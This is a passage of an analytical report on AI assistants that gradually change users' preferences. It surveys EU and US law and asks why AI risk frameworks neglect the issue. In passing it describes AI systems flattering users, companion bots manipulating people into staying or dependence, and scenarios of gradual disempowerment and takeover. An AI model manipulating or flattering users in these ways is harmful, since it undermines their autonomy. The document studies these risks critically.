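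### The ban on manipulation in the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. The European Commission's 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions. A regulator must establish all four, along with a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm.

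| Condition | What a regulator must show | The assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market | A company sold the system, put it into service or used it | Meets it |
| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable |
| Distortion | These appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | Doubtful |
| Harm | The result is significant harm, or is reasonably likely to be | Probably fails |

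The assistant is truthful, so its techniques are not deceptive. They could still be manipulative, because the ban covers influence that people know about but can't control or resist. The ban also doesn't require anyone to intend harm. The Commission says a system may learn manipulative techniques on its own, for instance by exploiting human feedback during training. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions. The ban is wider than Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which requires someone to intend to hide the influence. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's amendments during the negotiations added manipulative and deceptive techniques to a text that had mentioned only subliminal ones.

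The operator would reply that its assistant engages in lawful persuasion, which the ban does not cover. The Commission's example of persuasion is a system that makes personalised recommendations using transparent algorithms, users' preferences and user controls. This assistant closely matches that example, so the outcome would probably depend on how hard users find it to stop using it.

Distortion is harder to show because the test is whether the system impaired a decision. When the woman picks the assistant over her sister on a given day, she knows what both are like and chooses the one she prefers. Her preference has changed over hundreds of conversations, and perhaps none of them impaired a decision. A regulator's best argument would start from the Commission's view that an informed decision requires understanding how the system may affect one's behaviour. If nobody told her that a year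 of daily chats tends to crowd out other people, she arguably never made an informed decision to continue. But the operator could answer this by publishing a warning, without changing the assistant.

Even if a regulator proved distortion, it would probably fail to show significant harm. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harms, but not changed preferences. It judges whether a harm is significant by its severity, cumulative effects, scale and duration, and by the vulnerability of the people affected. One of its examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. That would be a much stronger case, but the harm would be the danger to the user's life, and the change in what she wanted would matter only as a cause of that danger. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, friendlier chatbots made people want more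 AI companionship but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. A regulator with only this evidence could show that preferences changed, but not that anyone was significantly harmed.

The Commission also says that authorities should read the bans narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

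Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A regulator has to show exploitation, distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not that the system impaired an informed decision, since these people may be less able to make one. The 40-year-old is in none of the protected groups. Being lonely wouldn't put her in one, because the Commission says that anyone can be lonely and so loneliness is not a specific social or economic situation. Exploiting her loneliness could still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

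The answer could change if the same assistant were for children. The Commission's examples include a system that simulates human emotions and leads children to form an unhealthy attachment to it, which may hold back their social development. The Commission also worries that systems designed to keep children dependent could shape their values. It distinguishes these from ordinary attempts to engage users that respect children's autonomy and do them no significant harm.

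### Rules for platforms

The Digital Services Act has a lower threshold, because a regulator doesn't need to prove significant harm. Article 25 prohibits online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

The assistant would probably fall outside Article 25 for a different reason. An online platform, in the Act's sense, stores information from its users and spreads it to the public, as a video site does, but a conversation with a chatbot is private. Article 25 also excludes practices already covered by the EU's data protection law or its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which together cover much of what companies do to consumers online.

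Other articles require platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and, where they offer several ways of ranking, to let users choose between them. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. These rules would let the listener who became a fan of a band over one weekend switch to a feed that ignores her history, although that feed might just show her whatever is popular. The rules are not suited to an assistant whose users want it to remember them.

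The largest platforms must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to users' well-being. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had not done enough about its addictive design, such as endless scrolling and autoplay. This part of the Digital Services Act could cover gradual changes in users' preferences better than the AI Act, because it concerns the effects of a whole service rather than a single distorted decision. But it applies only to very large platforms and search engines.

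### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It was still a proposal in early December, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council of member states had taken a position when it was published. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that it and the proposed KIDS Act, which aims to protect children online, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

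The new Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 of the Act would apply a ban much like Article 25's to every trader with an online interface, whether or not it runs a platform. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases, and the rules would apply a year after the law entered into force.

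This would remove two of the obstacles in the assistant's case, because its operator would be covered and nobody would have to prove significant harm. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that continuing to use a service would also expressly count as a "transactional decision", so a regulator could challenge a design that keeps people talking even if they buy nothing. Personal circumstances could also make a user vulnerable, if they were grave enough to impair her judgment. A recently bereaved user might qualify, though ordinary loneliness probably wouldn't be enough.

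A regulator would still have to show that the assistant manipulates people or distorts their behaviour, so the proposal's rules on addictive features may matter more. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026), users could switch off features such as endless scrolling. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on a draft that journalists saw before publication, adds that the draft covered AI systems that prolong use by simulating personal relationships, which would nearly describe this assistant.

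A right to switch a feature off helps people who want to use it less. The woman no longer wants to, so she has no reason to switch it off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects more generally that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. In the *Compass* trial, people who had to start the process themselves almost never refined their preferences, which supports this objection. Keeping such features off until a user turns them on would help more, because the user would then choose before the assistant had changed what she wanted.

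Companies oppose the proposal for other reasons. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing law already deals with these harms. Existing law may deal with a shop that hides its cancellation button, but it is hard to argue that it deals with the assistant.

The American technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) argues that "addictive design" confuses addiction with engagement. It says there is no clinical evidence that the features in question cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television. This is a good objection to the word "addictive", and it would be a strong one against banning the features. It is weaker against a right to switch them off, because people may want to turn off autoplay even if it isn't addictive.

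The Commission's case for the law also shows that the law has little to do with preferences. Its impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer losses, including the value of lost time. If the woman is glad to spend her evenings with the assistant, it isn't clear that she has lost any time.

### Design and content in American courts

American plaintiffs have had to separate a product's design from its content. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects websites from liability as publishers of what other people post. The First Amendment also protects many of their decisions about what to publish. A girl who sues a video site because its dieting videos made her ill will therefore probably lose. She has a better chance if she argues that autoplay and late-night notifications kept her watching for six hours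 a day, because the company created those features and could change them without removing any videos.

A rough test is whether the complaint would still hold if all the videos had been about something else. Companies argue that it wouldn't, because an endless feed of dull videos wouldn't keep anyone awake. Courts have drawn the line in different places. In 2023 the federal judge overseeing many of these lawsuits considered each feature separately. She allowed product-defect claims about weak parental controls and accounts that were hard to delete, but not those about endless feeds and recommendation algorithms.

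The first major trials ended in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood said that their design had damaged her mental health. The jury found YouTube and Meta, Instagram's owner, negligent and awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. That same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties for breaking the state's consumer protection law. That was closer to a deception case, since it was largely about child safety and what Meta had told the public about it.

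The Los Angeles verdict shows that a jury can hold a company responsible for a design without deciding that any post was unlawful. But negligence requires an injury, and the plaintiff's was to her mental health. The woman who prefers the assistant to her sister has no illness to show a jury and doesn't think anyone has wronged her, so she is unlikely to sue. Her sister gets fewer phone calls from her, but the law doesn't treat that as an injury.

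Design is also harder to separate from content in a chatbot. A feed's operator can remove autoplay and leave the videos alone, but an assistant's warmth consists of the words it produces. Section 230 may not protect these words, because the company's own software writes them, but the First Amendment might. In 2025, in a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at an early stage that a companion chatbot's output was protected speech. The companies later settled, so the court never made a final ruling on the question.

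### Companion chatbot laws

Several American states now regulate companion chatbots directly. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, has similar rules on suicide and requires disclosure where a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human. It also adds protections for children, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break, and allows people injured by a violation to sue.

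The assistant could comply with both laws and still change the woman's preferences. She has always known that it is software, and experiments give little reason to expect reminders to make much difference. In Cheng and colleagues' study, labelling flattery as AI-written did not detectably weaken its effect on people.

An earlier version of the California bill addressed the problem more directly. It would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other techniques that encourage more use, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. Washington State passed a law in 2026 that adopts part of this idea but protects only minors. From 2027, operators must take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from using manipulative techniques to prolong an emotional relationship with a child, such as acting hurt when the child wants to leave.

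### The case for protecting autonomy directly

These laws mostly don't cover the assistant because they require more than a loss of autonomy, such as a false statement, an injury or a child's involvement. One response is to treat the loss of autonomy as a harm in its own right. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive design systematically undermines people's autonomy and well-being. They think this predictably results from business models that depend on engagement, and is made worse by how much more companies know than their customers. If they are right, pursuing one bad feature at a time will not be enough.

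Another argument starts from the usual defence of markets, that they give consumers what they want. This defence becomes circular if sellers also produce the wants. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made this point about advertising in *The Affluent Society* (1958). In a 1961 reply, Friedrich Hayek agreed that people learn most of their wants from others but denied that this makes the wants less important. Nobody is born wanting to read novels, for example, and novelists help to create the demand for their own books.

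Hayek's reply refutes the claim that a want is worthless because a seller helped to produce it, but it doesn't show that every way of producing wants is acceptable. An AI system can monitor each user and adjust what it shows next to keep her awake, which a novelist can't do with a reader. The law could therefore accept that companies influence tastes and still restrict how they do it.

### Who would judge which wants are authentic

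The main objection is that a state with the power to protect authentic preferences must decide which ones those are. Officials might conclude that the woman's fondness for the assistant isn't really hers, although she says it is. A government that disliked a religious minority or a protest movement could also abuse the power, claiming that an algorithm had produced its members' convictions to justify closing the sites where they met. Philosophers disagree about what makes a preference someone's own, so officials would have no agreed test to restrain them.

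This objection is decisive against any law that lets officials rule on the preferences themselves, but it has less force against laws about how companies may influence people. Courts already apply a rule of this kind to gifts. If an old man signs his house over to his carer, a judge can cancel the gift because the carer dominated him, without deciding who deserved the house. The rule isn't perfectly neutral, since judges usually become suspicious only when a gift looks strange. A regulator would be tempted to be selective in the same way, and might investigate an app that made people love gambling but ignore one that used identical methods to make them love exercise.

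In the United States, the First Amendment also limits how governments can regulate feeds. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show, under its own standards, as protected expression. It left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to how users behave. If such feeds aren't protected, states would have more freedom to regulate them than feeds that apply a platform's own standards.

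A law about process could require the assistant's operator to leave relationship-building features off by default, let users see and delete what the assistant has stored about them, and test for a year how its design changes the time they spend with other people. Regulators could check this without deciding whether the woman should prefer her sister. They would still have to choose which effects operators must measure, and a government that cares about family life would choose differently from one that cares about productivity. Publishing the results would at least let current and prospective users judge the effects for themselves.

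## Why accident, misuse and deception dominate discussion

People who write about AI risk may say little about changed preferences because they overlook the problem or because they think other problems are worse. Threats to human autonomy get modest attention in lists of AI risks, surveys of experts and companies' safety rules. But the concern is usually that people will rely on AI too much or hand decisions over to it, and seldom that their preferences will change.

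### How often autonomy appears in lists of risks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorts them into 24 categories. One category, loss of human agency and autonomy, covers people who delegate key decisions to AI, feel disempowered or can no longer shape a fulfilling life. In the April 2025 version, which had 1,612 risks from 65 documents, this category contained 3% of the risks and appeared in 33% of the documents. An even split would put about 4% of the risks in each category, so autonomy was only slightly below average. Some subjects get far less attention, such as risks from AI systems interacting with each other, which only 7% of frameworks in the current version cover.

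These counts are a rough guide, since an author who lists ten kinds of cyberattack adds ten risks to the total. Slattery and colleagues also split AI's influence on people across several categories, with filter bubbles under misinformation, emotional dependence under overreliance, and targeted manipulation under malicious use. A feed that changes its users' tastes could fit several categories or none, because none of the 24 definitions mentions preferences. The 3% figure is therefore probably too low for writing about AI's influence in general and too high for writing about changes in what people want.

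*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) shows a similar pattern when it compares its categories with those of other frameworks. Its categories for bias, privacy, and security and misuse have close matches in ten or more of them. Its autonomy category covers overreliance, loss of skills, loss of meaningful human control, and the tendency to trust machine output too readily.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate how well about 1,000 law and policy documents, mostly from the US federal government, cover the same 24 categories. In a March 2026 snapshot, the best-covered risks were security vulnerabilities, governance failure, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The worst-covered included AI welfare, power centralisation and environmental harm. Autonomy was in neither group. The ratings are approximate, and the initiative's earlier *AI Governance Map*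 warned that its result for governance failure was unusable because the model had applied the term incorrectly.

In policy, accident and misuse get much of the attention, as concerns about unreliable systems and security, but so do privacy and transparency. Deception is less prominent than the phrase "accident, misuse and deception" suggests.

### What experts worry about

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method. In each of three rounds in late 2025, the experts anonymously rated how much harm each of 24 risks would do by 2030 and gave their reasons. Before the later rounds, they saw what the others had written and could change their answers. Each expert also picked the three risks that concerned them most.

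The five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. The experts estimated that if governments and companies carried on as usual, dangerous capabilities would have a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, and weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance. Loss of human agency was not in the top five for severity or for concern. But the experts estimated that each of the 24 risks would have at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical steps to prevent one.

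These are opinions, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Still, the opinions show that experts don't think only about accidents, misuse and deception. Competition and power centralisation, which are structural risks, ranked about as high as weapons. Two of the five most common concerns, disinformation and the loss of a shared reality, are about AI's influence on people, though mainly on what they believe.

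The experts ranked overreliance, which includes emotional dependence on AI, eighth among their concerns but only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may give more weight to vivid risks outside their own field, or that the severity scale leaves out something the experts care about.

### What AI companies track

In December 2023, OpenAI published a draft framework for managing the worst dangers from its models. It tracked four: cyberattacks; biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons; models acting on their own; and persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and said it would address it through its rules for how models behave, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

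Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. It set a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies that sign it must assess. Anthropic wrote in the 2024 version of its safety policy that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but that it didn't yet understand the danger well enough to make commitments about it.

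Companies had considered influence and disagreed about how to handle it. OpenAI's former risk category covered changing what people believe or do, while Google DeepMind's treats influence as a kind of misuse. An assistant whose operator tunes it to encourage daily visits would fall outside both, because nobody is misusing it and its users may believe nothing false. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for model behaviour cover some of this, but breaking them doesn't have the same consequences as crossing a danger threshold.

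The clearest evidence that these risks are not totally neglected is the second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They narrowed the report to risks at the frontier of AI and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition had covered. But they added a seven-page section on human autonomy, as long as the sections on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical risks. They warn that relying on AI may weaken critical thinking, and that a small share of people who use companion apps seem to become lonelier and less sociable. One of the two lead writers, Carina Prunkl, is the philosopher who argued that developers should find out whether users endorse their decisions on reflection.

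Even so, Bengio and colleagues cover influence and manipulation under malicious use, and autonomy under systemic risks. A reader interested in a well-meaning company whose product changes people's tastes would have to combine the two sections.

### Harms that nobody reports

One possible reason for the gap is that preferences can change gradually, without a distinct event to report. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, someone can file a report giving the time, place and victim. A listener who gradually lost interest in jazz could not say which day it happened.

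Researchers build some lists of AI risks from reported incidents, and these lists leave out harms that nobody reports. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) added nine frameworks to the repository, including one based on 499 reported incidents involving generative AI and another based on 135 involving chatbots. Governance problems, social effects and threats to human agency together account for fewer than 15% of incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports.

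But a harm doesn't have to be sudden to get attention. Data centres' carbon emissions build up over years, yet the experts in the Delphi study gave environmental harm a 12% chance of becoming catastrophic even with practical countermeasures. Emissions are easier to study because power companies meter electricity and scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air since the 1950s. Smoking also harms people slowly, and researchers established the harm by following smokers for years and counting deaths from lung cancer. Nobody keeps an equivalent record of what people want. The lack of a measured outcome therefore explains why preference shaping gets less attention better than the lack of a sudden event does.

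*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of 86 papers, lists the difficulty of recognising harm among the main sources of systemic risk.

There is also usually no one to complain, since a person who is happy with how a product changed what he wants won't write to a regulator. The history of social media fits this explanation, because much of the political pressure came from parents of children who had become ill or died. A lack of complaints is more likely to keep a subject out of courts and legislatures, which mostly respond to people who say they have been wronged. It can't keep a subject away from researchers, who can study harms they have only imagined. People constantly discuss extinction from AI, for example, though it has no living victims either.

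Two studies of AI policy suggest that lawmakers prefer problems they already know how to handle. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says the coverage patterns it found may reflect how easily a risk fits existing legal concepts. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports average coverage scores of 1.04 for alignment and control risks and 0.35 for human and societal risks, and concludes that coverage follows what existing institutions can do. This is plausible, but both studies inferred it from what the documents cover, without asking lawmakers why they left anything out.

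### Scales built on deaths and dollars

How experts measure severity is a better-documented cause. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, and gave them examples of each level for ten kinds of harm. The table shows three of these kinds.

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Human and civil rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor restrictions |
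| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant restrictions on thousands of people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major violations affecting thousands |
| Severe | Up to a million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations affecting up to millions |
| Catastrophic | More than a million deaths | More than $100 billion | Loss of all rights, or a global human rights disaster |

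The other seven are damage to infrastructure, damage to property, damage to the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, harm to democratic norms and loss of privacy. None of the ten covers whether people's preferences are their own.

Suppose a feed leads 50 million people to watch half an hour more each day than they would want to on reflection. Over five years, they lose about 46 billion hours. An expert who counts only direct financial losses would call this negligible, because there are none. One who values each hour at $3 would put the loss at about $137 billion and call it catastrophic. The scale doesn't specify which method to use, so the rating depends almost entirely on how the expert converts lost time into money.

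Some experts made such translations in their comments. One argued that harm from overreliance must be more than minor because a lawyer who relies on a chatbot's invented cases could easily cost a client $10,000. Another justified a rating for loss of agency by predicting suicides among people who use AI for emotional support. These are real harms, but neither expert rated the loss of agency itself. The scale still allowed high ratings, and a third expert gave loss of agency a 10% chance of catastrophe because of "gradual disempowerment and value lock-in".

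Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are easier to picture for security risks than for gradual social change, and that this could have skewed the results toward security risks. The five-year limit has a similar effect, because a harm that takes twenty years to build up is rated only on its first five years.

This could explain why overreliance scored so much lower on severity than on concern, but so could a difference in who answered. Everyone chose their top three concerns, while only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity. The specialists in overreliance may know that it is less serious than other experts think. Asking all 272 experts to rate its severity, with and without an extra column for autonomy, would help separate the two explanations.

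Severity scales also affect what companies do. Under its written 2025 framework, OpenAI tracked a danger only if it met five conditions. One was that the harm could be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Another was that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". A slow change in what people want would probably fail the severity condition and might well fail the other.

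### Short tests and satisfied users

OpenAI also required a danger to be measurable. This is reasonable, since a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But a company might then fail to track a danger because it has no good test, and fail to develop a test because it isn't tracking the danger.

Testing whether a model changes people's preferences takes many participants and a long time. A company can give a new model thousands of questions overnight and have another model grade the answers. But to measure how a month of friendly conversation with a model affects people, Kirk and colleagues had to recruit more than 2,000 people to talk with one for four weeks. Measuring the effects of a year of conversation would take a year, and the company might have replaced the model by then. Companies therefore have good reason to prefer quick tests, even if they care about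 slow effects.

Short tests missed some of these problems in Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot and in the flattering update to ChatGPT, so a company could easily overlook them in its own product. Short tests are less clearly the reason academics and governments say little about these problems, since neither has to approve a new model every few months.

User satisfaction causes a different difficulty, because it can make a harmful result look like a success. Suppose a year-long trial found that users of an assistant saw their friends less and were happier with their lives. A product manager would report a success, and so would many economists, who usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies the preferences people have. In a well-known 1977 article, George Stigler and Gary Becker recommended that economists treat tastes as stable and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices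 and incomes. An analyst who follows that advice won't conclude from any data that preferences have changed.

Treating satisfaction as success also has a respectable motive, since people who doubt that others know what they want have often gone on to boss them about. Researchers may avoid the subject partly because they don't want to tell happy users that something is wrong with them. I know of no survey that has asked researchers about this, so it is a guess.

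### Commercial interest and researchers' training

Companies that earn money from engagement have an obvious reason not to look for harm in it. Saeri and colleagues describe a more general version of this problem, in which developers who slow down to prevent harm bear the losses themselves while everyone else benefits.

Commercial interest could explain what companies have put in their frameworks. A developer can stop criminals from using its chatbot to manipulate people without losing many paying customers, but it would lose more revenue if it stopped optimising for return visits. It is harder to tell whether this was the motive. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework even though its parent company owns YouTube, which has as much to lose as any business from rules about influence. OpenAI gave other reasons for removing persuasion from its framework, and those may have been its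 real reasons.

Only about 4% of the Delphi panel's experts who named their employer worked for a leading AI company, and about 45% worked for universities. If commercial interest were the main cause of the neglect, such a panel should have ranked overreliance much higher. Commercial interest probably matters more because platforms hold the records that would show how tastes change over years, and outsiders can't do the research without them.

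The early agenda papers set a vocabulary for AI risk. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, defined its subject as accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. A 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues covered malicious use. By 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe were complaining that people sorted every risk into one of these two groups. Another common explanation is the training of AI researchers. Computer scientists learn to treat the reward function as fixed, which makes it easy to forget that a person's evaluations can change.

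However, the field may not lack people who know about autonomy. In the Delphi study, 127 experts listed loss of human agency as a risk they had expertise in, slightly more than the 125 who listed AI systems pursuing their own goals and many more than the 84 who listed weapons and cyberattacks. The experts judged their own expertise, and many may know more about delegation than about changes in preference. The combination of skills that Franklin and colleagues wanted to bring together in their proposed field of "Preference Science" seems scarcer.

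### Whether other risks deserve priority

All these explanations assume that this risk deserves more attention than it gets. But experts may have compared it with other risks and correctly decided that a pandemic started with AI's help would be much worse than slightly changing the tastes of a billion people.

The risks that experts think most severe do not always get the most coverage. Weapons and cyberattacks rank near the top of the experts' list, and companies track them closely. Power centralisation is also near the top, but it is one of the worst-covered risks in the policy documents. Environmental harm is poorly covered too, although it is one of only five risks that the experts thought had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even with practical countermeasures. Bias and privacy get some of the broadest coverage, but neither is among the five most severe. The experts and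 the policy documents come from different places, so this comparison is loose, but it shows that severity explains only part of the pattern.

Changed preferences may still get so little attention because they do less severe harm than other risks. The low rank of overreliance is evidence for this, even allowing for the faults of the scale. The experiments described earlier also found mostly small effects, and a funder with one grant to give could reasonably choose pandemic prevention.

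But a funder should also ask what the next grant would achieve. If a hundred teams work on dangerous capabilities and two work on changed preferences, one more team on preferences may learn more than one more on capabilities. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how easy each risk would be to reduce, so their ranking isn't enough to decide how to divide the money. One of their experts chose loss of agency as a top concern partly because it was likely to be neglected, and argued that the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes might come within five years.

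### How a gradual harm could become a catastrophe

Some researchers think slow harms should still rank among the most serious AI risks. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, contrasts decisive risks with accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken a society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived.

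Some invented numbers show how much difference this could make. Suppose a country can withstand every shock except a very large one, which has a 1 in 200 chance of happening in any year. If *p* is the yearly chance of a shock too big to withstand, then

chance of collapse within *n* years = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Over 30 years this comes to about 14%. If distrust and dependence have weakened the country so that a smaller shock, with a 1 in 20 chance each year, would be enough to cause a collapse, the chance over 30 years rises to about 79%. The shocks are no more frequent in this case than before.

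Changed preferences could contribute to this. People in a town might come to prefer an assistant's summary of the news to the local paper, and the paper might close for lack of readers. This might do little harm for years. But if criminals then took over the assistant during a flood and sent out false evacuation orders, there would be no reporters left to correct them. Investigators would record the disaster as misuse, and they would be right about the trigger. If Kasirzadeh's account is correct, this is another reason slow causes seldom appear in the records.

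*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without a sudden shock or any AI system seeking power. As Saeri and colleagues summarise it, economies, states and cultures have had to serve people fairly well because they depended on human labour, thought and consent. Workers could strike, customers could shop elsewhere and voters could remove a government. These checks weaken as AI replaces people in each of these roles. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that changes in one area would speed up changes in the others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that favour them further.

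Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI replacing people, but preference shaping could weaken the same checks while people still take part. A customer's freedom to leave pushes a company to treat her well only if the company can't change what she wants. If it can, she may stay and be satisfied, but her loyalty is no evidence that it treats her well. The same is true of a voter whose priorities come partly from a feed the government controls.

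### Reasons to expect something milder

Both arguments describe how a catastrophe could happen but offer little evidence about how likely it is. The measured effects are small, and far short of the end of human self-government. Switching to X's algorithmic feed moved people's political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations, and a month with a friendly chatbot raised users' interest in AI companionship by about six points out of 100.

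Small average effects can matter more in a population than in a person. If opinions follow a bell curve and everyone moves 0.12 standard deviations in one direction, the share of people more than two standard deviations from the old average in that direction rises from 2.3% to 3.0%, an increase of about a third. The same shift would decide a close election. But this assumes that everyone moves the same way, and on X some groups barely moved. If one company's feed pushes its users to the right and another's pushes its users to the left, much of the effect on the average cancels out, though the two groups end up further apart. The effects are more likely to add up if most people use a few assistants that behave similarly because their developers trained them in similar ways.

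People also resist influence. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the extra appeal of the friendly chatbots had mostly worn off by the end of the month. Earlier generations worried that novels, radio and television would take over people's minds. All three changed what people wanted, but societies adapted. Unlike television, AI systems can adjust to each person, but this difference is less worrying because such adjustment added very little influence in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

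People can usually lose a taste they have acquired, and a government can ban a feature, but this is less reassuring because somebody has to want to undo the change. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the old model and others because they preferred how it wrote. OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. Given these mixed motives, the protest is weak evidence of lock-in, but it does show that users' attachment can make a product harder to withdraw. The problem would be worse after twenty years, when many adults would have grown up with such assistants and few would remember what they wanted without them.

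The harm would stay modest if the effects level off within months, differ between products and fade when people stop using them. It could become very large if the effects keep building for years, push most people the same way and make them less willing to reverse the change. The seven-week experiment on X is weak evidence that effects on opinion level off but that some of them last. The longest chatbot experiments described here ran for about a month, which is too short to tell.

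Someone who thinks AI could help to kill millions of people within five years may accept all this and still want to deal with that danger first. It is reasonable to prioritize money and political effort this way. But a five-year study of preferences takes five years however many people work on it, while adding researchers can often speed up work on an urgent danger. If researchers wait to start the study until the urgent dangers are under control, most people may already be using these assistants, leaving hardly anyone to compare them with.
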